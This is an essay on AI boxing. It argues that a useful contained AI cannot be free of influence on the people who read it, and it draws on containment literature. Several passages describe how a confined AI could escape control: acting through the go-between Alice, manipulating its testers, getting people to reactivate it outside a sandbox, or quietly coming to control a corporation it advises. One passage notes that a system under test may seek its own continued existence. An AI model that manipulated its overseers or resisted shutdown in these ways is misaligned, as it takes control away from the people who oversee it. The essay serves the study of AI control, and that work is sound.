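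One partial remedy is to calculate the result for every combination of choices. The analysts had four choices to make before the final recommendation, each with two options, so an AI could easily run all 16 possible analyses. If all 16 put the gain above the cooperative's threshold, the agent's preferences hardly matter. If only nine do, the board can see that the recommendation depends on choices it should make for itself. The town engineer could compare repair with replacement over 15, 30 and 50 years, but only after noticing that the number of years was a choice.

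## Whether a useful box can be free of influence

The town engineer who compares costs over 15, 30 and 50 years still has to act on one of the results, and running the system would be pointless otherwise. This suggests a general argument that no box can be both useful and free of influence:

1. A boxed system is useful only if its output changes what someone does.
2. Its output changes what people do by changing what they believe.
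3. Physical barriers can't tell the changes of belief that operators want from those they don't want.
4. Therefore, physical containment alone can't limit the system's epistemic influence without also limiting its usefulness.

Decision theory gives the opening premise an exact form. Let W be the facts that matter, O the system's output, and U(a, W) the value of taking action a when the facts are W. A reader without the system picks the action with the highest expected value. A reader with the system can pick again after each output, so the system is worth

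V = E[maxₐ E[U(a, W) | O]] − maxₐ E[U(a, W)].

V is zero if the same action is best for every output. It is also zero under noninterference, because the output then carries no information about W.

The chemist's boxed system lights a red lamp for "toxic" and a green one for "safe". Suppose that selling a safe compound earns £10 million, selling a toxic one loses £30 million, and shelving a compound costs nothing. If half of all compounds are toxic, selling loses £10 million on average, so a chemist without the lamps shelves everything. If the lamps are right 90% of the time, selling only when the green lamp lights earns an average of £3 million per compound tested. But if the lamps are wrong 90% of the time and the chemist still trusts them, the same policy loses an average of £13 million. A chemist who ignored the lamps would avoid that loss but also give up the gain.

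### Alice

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument with an imaginary go-between. Developers could bury an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but that would be "safe, but useless". So they let the AI talk to one person, Alice, and hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Because no human could have built the technology alone, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her.

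The argument works even if nobody lies to Alice and she is happy to help. She follows the AI's instructions because that is what the project is for. People often take the argument as a claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that it probably could, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The example supports two claims, and the first is much stronger. An AI with no effect on the world is useless almost by definition. The second claim, that developers lose the safety of the box once they let the AI have any effect, depends on how little Alice understands of what the AI gives her. She could check a shorter route for a delivery lorry by adding up the miles before the lorry left, but she would have no such check on plans for a machine that no engineer could follow. *If Anyone Builds It* compares checking such plans to inspecting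 a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick people. Most of what people ask of present systems is harder to check than the lorry's route and easier to check than the alien machine.

### Whether the premises hold

When a system's answer only confirms a plan, consulting it was useful only because its answer might have been different. Such cases seem to be exceptions to the premise that useful output has to change what someone does, since an engineer who already intends to repair a bridge will still repair it after the system confirms the plan. The same reasoning applies to the chemist's red lamp. The chemist would have shelved the compound without it, so the lamps are useful only because the green one sometimes lights up.

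Developers may box a system only to test it and throw away every answer it gives, but the tests are still meant to change what they believe about the system. They use those beliefs to decide whether to retrain, release or delete it. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists goals that a capable system under test would probably have, including the continued existence of systems like itself and some influence outside the test environment. A system with those goals would have a strong reason to care what its testers conclude. Babcock and colleagues add that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

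The premise about belief has a clearer exception, because software can act on an answer that nobody reads. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) cites automated trading, where a software glitch lost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Connecting a boxed system to such software removes the human reader but lets the system act directly on the world, which the box was meant to prevent.

Engineers can limit what a machine does by restricting the settings it accepts. If an AI chooses the temperature of a greenhouse, a controller that rejects any setting outside 15 to 25 degrees limits the harm from a bad choice, whatever the AI's reason for making it. Nobody can limit the harm from a sentence in the same way, because its reader might do almost anything in response.

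Some people in the chain add little more judgement than the software would. Sotala describes missile defences that give a person a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and robots that point out hidden snipers to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust such a robot could be seen as carrying out its orders, and arming the robot would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. Officials may also follow an AI's recommendation to avoid blame, even if they privately think it is wrong. These officials still think the recommendation is wrong, but they have come to believe that disagreeing is risky. The premise therefore holds only if "belief" covers more than opinions about the subject. The same is true for the people who signed petitions they already supported.

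The premise that barriers can't separate wanted from unwanted influence is easy to accept, because people struggle to separate them too. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) call distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence a central challenge in assessing language models. Their benchmark draws on deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue after receiving balanced information. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that rewarding models for leaving people's views alone instead might teach them to stop users from changing their minds even when the users want to.

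A sandbox provides no way to compare a person's change of mind with the result of a balanced discussion. Operators could try to make that comparison themselves, but if they are asking the AI about an unsolved problem, there may be no informed discussion to use as a standard.

Proof checking shows that some filters can separate wanted influence from unwanted influence. Suppose operators write down a theorem themselves and let nothing out of the box except the checker's verdict on the system's proof. If the checker works, the system can convince them of the theorem only if it is true, which is the change of belief they wanted. The system could still mislead them by withholding a proof. This example refutes the broad claim that every useful output can carry unwanted influence. It doesn't refute the argument about physical containment alone, because a proof checker examines the content of a message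 and so isn't a physical barrier.

### Reducing influence without understanding it

The conclusion is weaker than it first appears because a barrier can reduce harmful influence more than useful influence without distinguishing between them. A lock on the laboratory door, for example, keeps out people who don't need the system's advice, whether that advice is good or bad. Physical measures can control who reads the output, how often they read it, what record they leave and when it stops.

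Records are easier to keep when every conversation passes through one terminal. They matter because, in the conspiracy experiments, a second model could undo the persuasion when it had the whole conversation. If a manager consults a chatbot on a private phone, colleagues have no record to review afterwards.

A laboratory choosing which alloy to study next loses little by waiting for a conversation's effect to fade, but a hospital with a patient in the emergency department can't wait.

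It is less clear how much limiting each person's exposure helps. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk based on research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes influence as accumulating over repeated contact. But in the eight-week covert experiment, people who had more of the persuasive conversations did not change their views more than those who had fewer. Operators should rotate the staff who read the answers if influence does accumulate, but otherwise rotation would mostly leave them with less experienced readers.

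Gausen also reports on deception games in which 16,000 participants had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than people at getting secrets out of the participants. Operators who want to keep facts about themselves from a boxed system may therefore be better off submitting written questions than chatting with it.

Operators of a boxed system can also stop it. If the box has worked, no copy is running elsewhere, so switching off one machine ends the messages, though not the beliefs that earlier messages produced. But the operators have to want to switch it off. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people used models that sought a personal relationship to varying degrees. Participants came to seek more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and became most attached to models that were only moderately relationship-seeking.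 Operators with a technical question probably aren't looking for company, but the result is a reason not to base how long the system runs on their enthusiasm for it.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, with a sandbox in the way and useful work as a secondary objective. An AI capable of breaking out would then use that ability to turn itself off. A problem remains if the AI can't break out but can manipulate the people who question it. One possible answer is to let the AI also shut down by getting someone to visit a website, since an AI with a dangerous ability to manipulate people could surely do that.

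That might expose a system that manipulates people on purpose, although *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that the AI's work could trick people into reactivating it outside the sandbox. It would not expose unintended influence, such as an agent's habit of measuring productivity in a particular way.

### Human advisers

Governments and companies have long relied on persuasive advisers without isolating them. A finance minister's adviser may know far more economics than the minister does. Institutions respond by making advisers declare their financial interests, keeping minutes of meetings, asking rival advisers for a second opinion, and having someone other than the adviser sign the decision. They can also dismiss an adviser whose forecasts keep failing. These safeguards leave the adviser free to change the minister's mind, which is the purpose of having an adviser.

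Most of these rules could also apply to an AI. The ethics committee in Mainz applied one by making the tumour board decide before reading the models' text. An AI's greater persuasiveness doesn't rule this out, since in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed.

Other differences are harder to remove. The threat of dismissal or disgrace restrains people but may have no effect on a model. A minister who doubts one economist can consult another with a different education, while ten copies of the same model will tend to share its habits.

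Such rules can also weaken as the adviser succeeds. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The AI effectively controls the corporation, even though it is still confined. Human advisers sometimes become indispensable in the same way, but unlike an AI, they eventually retire.

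In Oberman's account, a person's power consists of the outcomes they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says, so any influence that passes to the adviser counts as control lost. People's freedom to ignore a system that can only talk is the common-sense reason to think it safe, but it protects them only to the extent that they can guarantee outcomes without the system. If the corporation has dismissed its own analysts, its managers can't guarantee much by ignoring the AI, even though nobody has altered the box since installing it.

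This suggests examining the organisation as often as the box. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that people must still be able to enforce a restriction after the system takes on a new role. The corporation could keep a few analysts working without the AI, so that it always has another decision to fall back on. It could also make disagreeing with the AI part of somebody's job, which would remove much of the fear of blame.

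### Five readers or ten million

Suppose two copies of one model run in identical sandboxes, so that each can affect the world only through its answers. Five trained analysts use one copy in a laboratory, and the public uses the other as a chatbot. Suppose also that one answer in 10,000 leads its reader to make a bad decision.

| | Laboratory system | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 | 10 million |
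| Answers per day | 100 | 50 million |
| Bad decisions | 1 every 100 days | 5,000 every day |

Someone who inspected only the sandboxes would rate the two systems as equally contained. The numbers are invented, but ten million is a modest audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day.

Much of that influence is benign or even beneficial, so cutting the number of readers also reduces the benefit. If the chatbot teaches mathematics to children, limiting it to five analysts would remove nearly all of its value along with its harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar trade-off: measures against manipulation could make AI systems less useful as educational tools. But if the system is answering a question about one laboratory's experiment, letting a sixth person read the answer may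 add nothing.

The laboratory system could still be more dangerous. Its five readers might be deciding whether to release a more powerful AI, while most of the chatbot's users are choosing a recipe or rewording an email. The analysts also write reports, so people who have never seen the system may act on what it wrote. And journalists and researchers have many chances to notice a slant in a chatbot with ten million users, while five people doing secret work may have no one else to compare answers with.

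Training does not make the analysts immune either. In the coin-flip trial, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The main advantage of having five readers rather than ten million people at home is that an employer can make the five write down their own view first, wait before acting and defend the answer to colleagues.

### Three views of boxing

*If Anyone Builds It* treats boxing a superintelligent AI as futile, partly because of Alice and partly because developers won't do it. AI companies connect their systems to the internet, email and photos because that makes money, and a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. According to the supplement, however, alignment (building an AI that wants good outcomes) could work in principle.

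The commercial part of this prediction has largely come true. Agents now work directly in people's files, although companies sandbox many of them. The futility argument is most convincing for a superintelligence that has its own aims and whose inventions nobody can check, and much less convincing for a small model that comments on hospital paperwork, because doctors can look at the scan themselves.

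Others see boxing as a useful addition to other safeguards. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) accepts that confinement alone is a poor solution but argues that it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. Turchin's model arranges all the known boxing ideas in many levels, following principles from nuclear safety engineering. Babcock and colleagues likewise argue that containment light enough for developers to adopt could still reduce the risks.

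Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that developers should always use physical controls, though these aren't enough to make an oracle safe. They were more hopeful about oracles than about AI in general because they thought containing an oracle and keeping it accurate was strictly simpler than making a general AI safe. On this view, a box is worthwhile even if it doesn't control beliefs, because it blocks the ways the system could act without going through people and lets the operators concentrate on what it writes.

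A third view is that boxing can help but would be insufficient even if it succeeded completely. Kaj Sotala expressed this view in a comment on the 2018 forum post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, where "x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The comment disputes the post's advice to "focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal". It is identifiable as Sotala's because its writer refers to Sotala's paper *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* as "my paper".

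Sotala objects that one group's perfectly boxed AI doesn't help if another group lets its own AI out. The other group might do so for profit, for criminal purposes, because they think confining an AI is wrong, or because they are confident that theirs is safe. They might also be desperate, like a dying person who hopes the AI will find a cure. None of these reasons involves the boxed AI influencing its readers. The corporate adviser, which Sotala lists as a separate possibility, does raise that danger, so on this view a successful box leaves two problems unsolved.

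Another participant replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew that boxing wasn't enough. The participant said that the world would end if several organisations had an oracle for a significant time, and that researchers were asking whether a group with the only oracle could save the world within six months. Sotala had found no mention of this in four papers on containment, but thought it plausible that the researchers believed it.

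If the reply is right, the box has to hold for only half a year. But the group would have to spend those months acting on the oracle's answers, probably including some that none of them could fully check. They would have little time to let an answer's influence fade, and everyone who carried out the plan would be in Alice's position.
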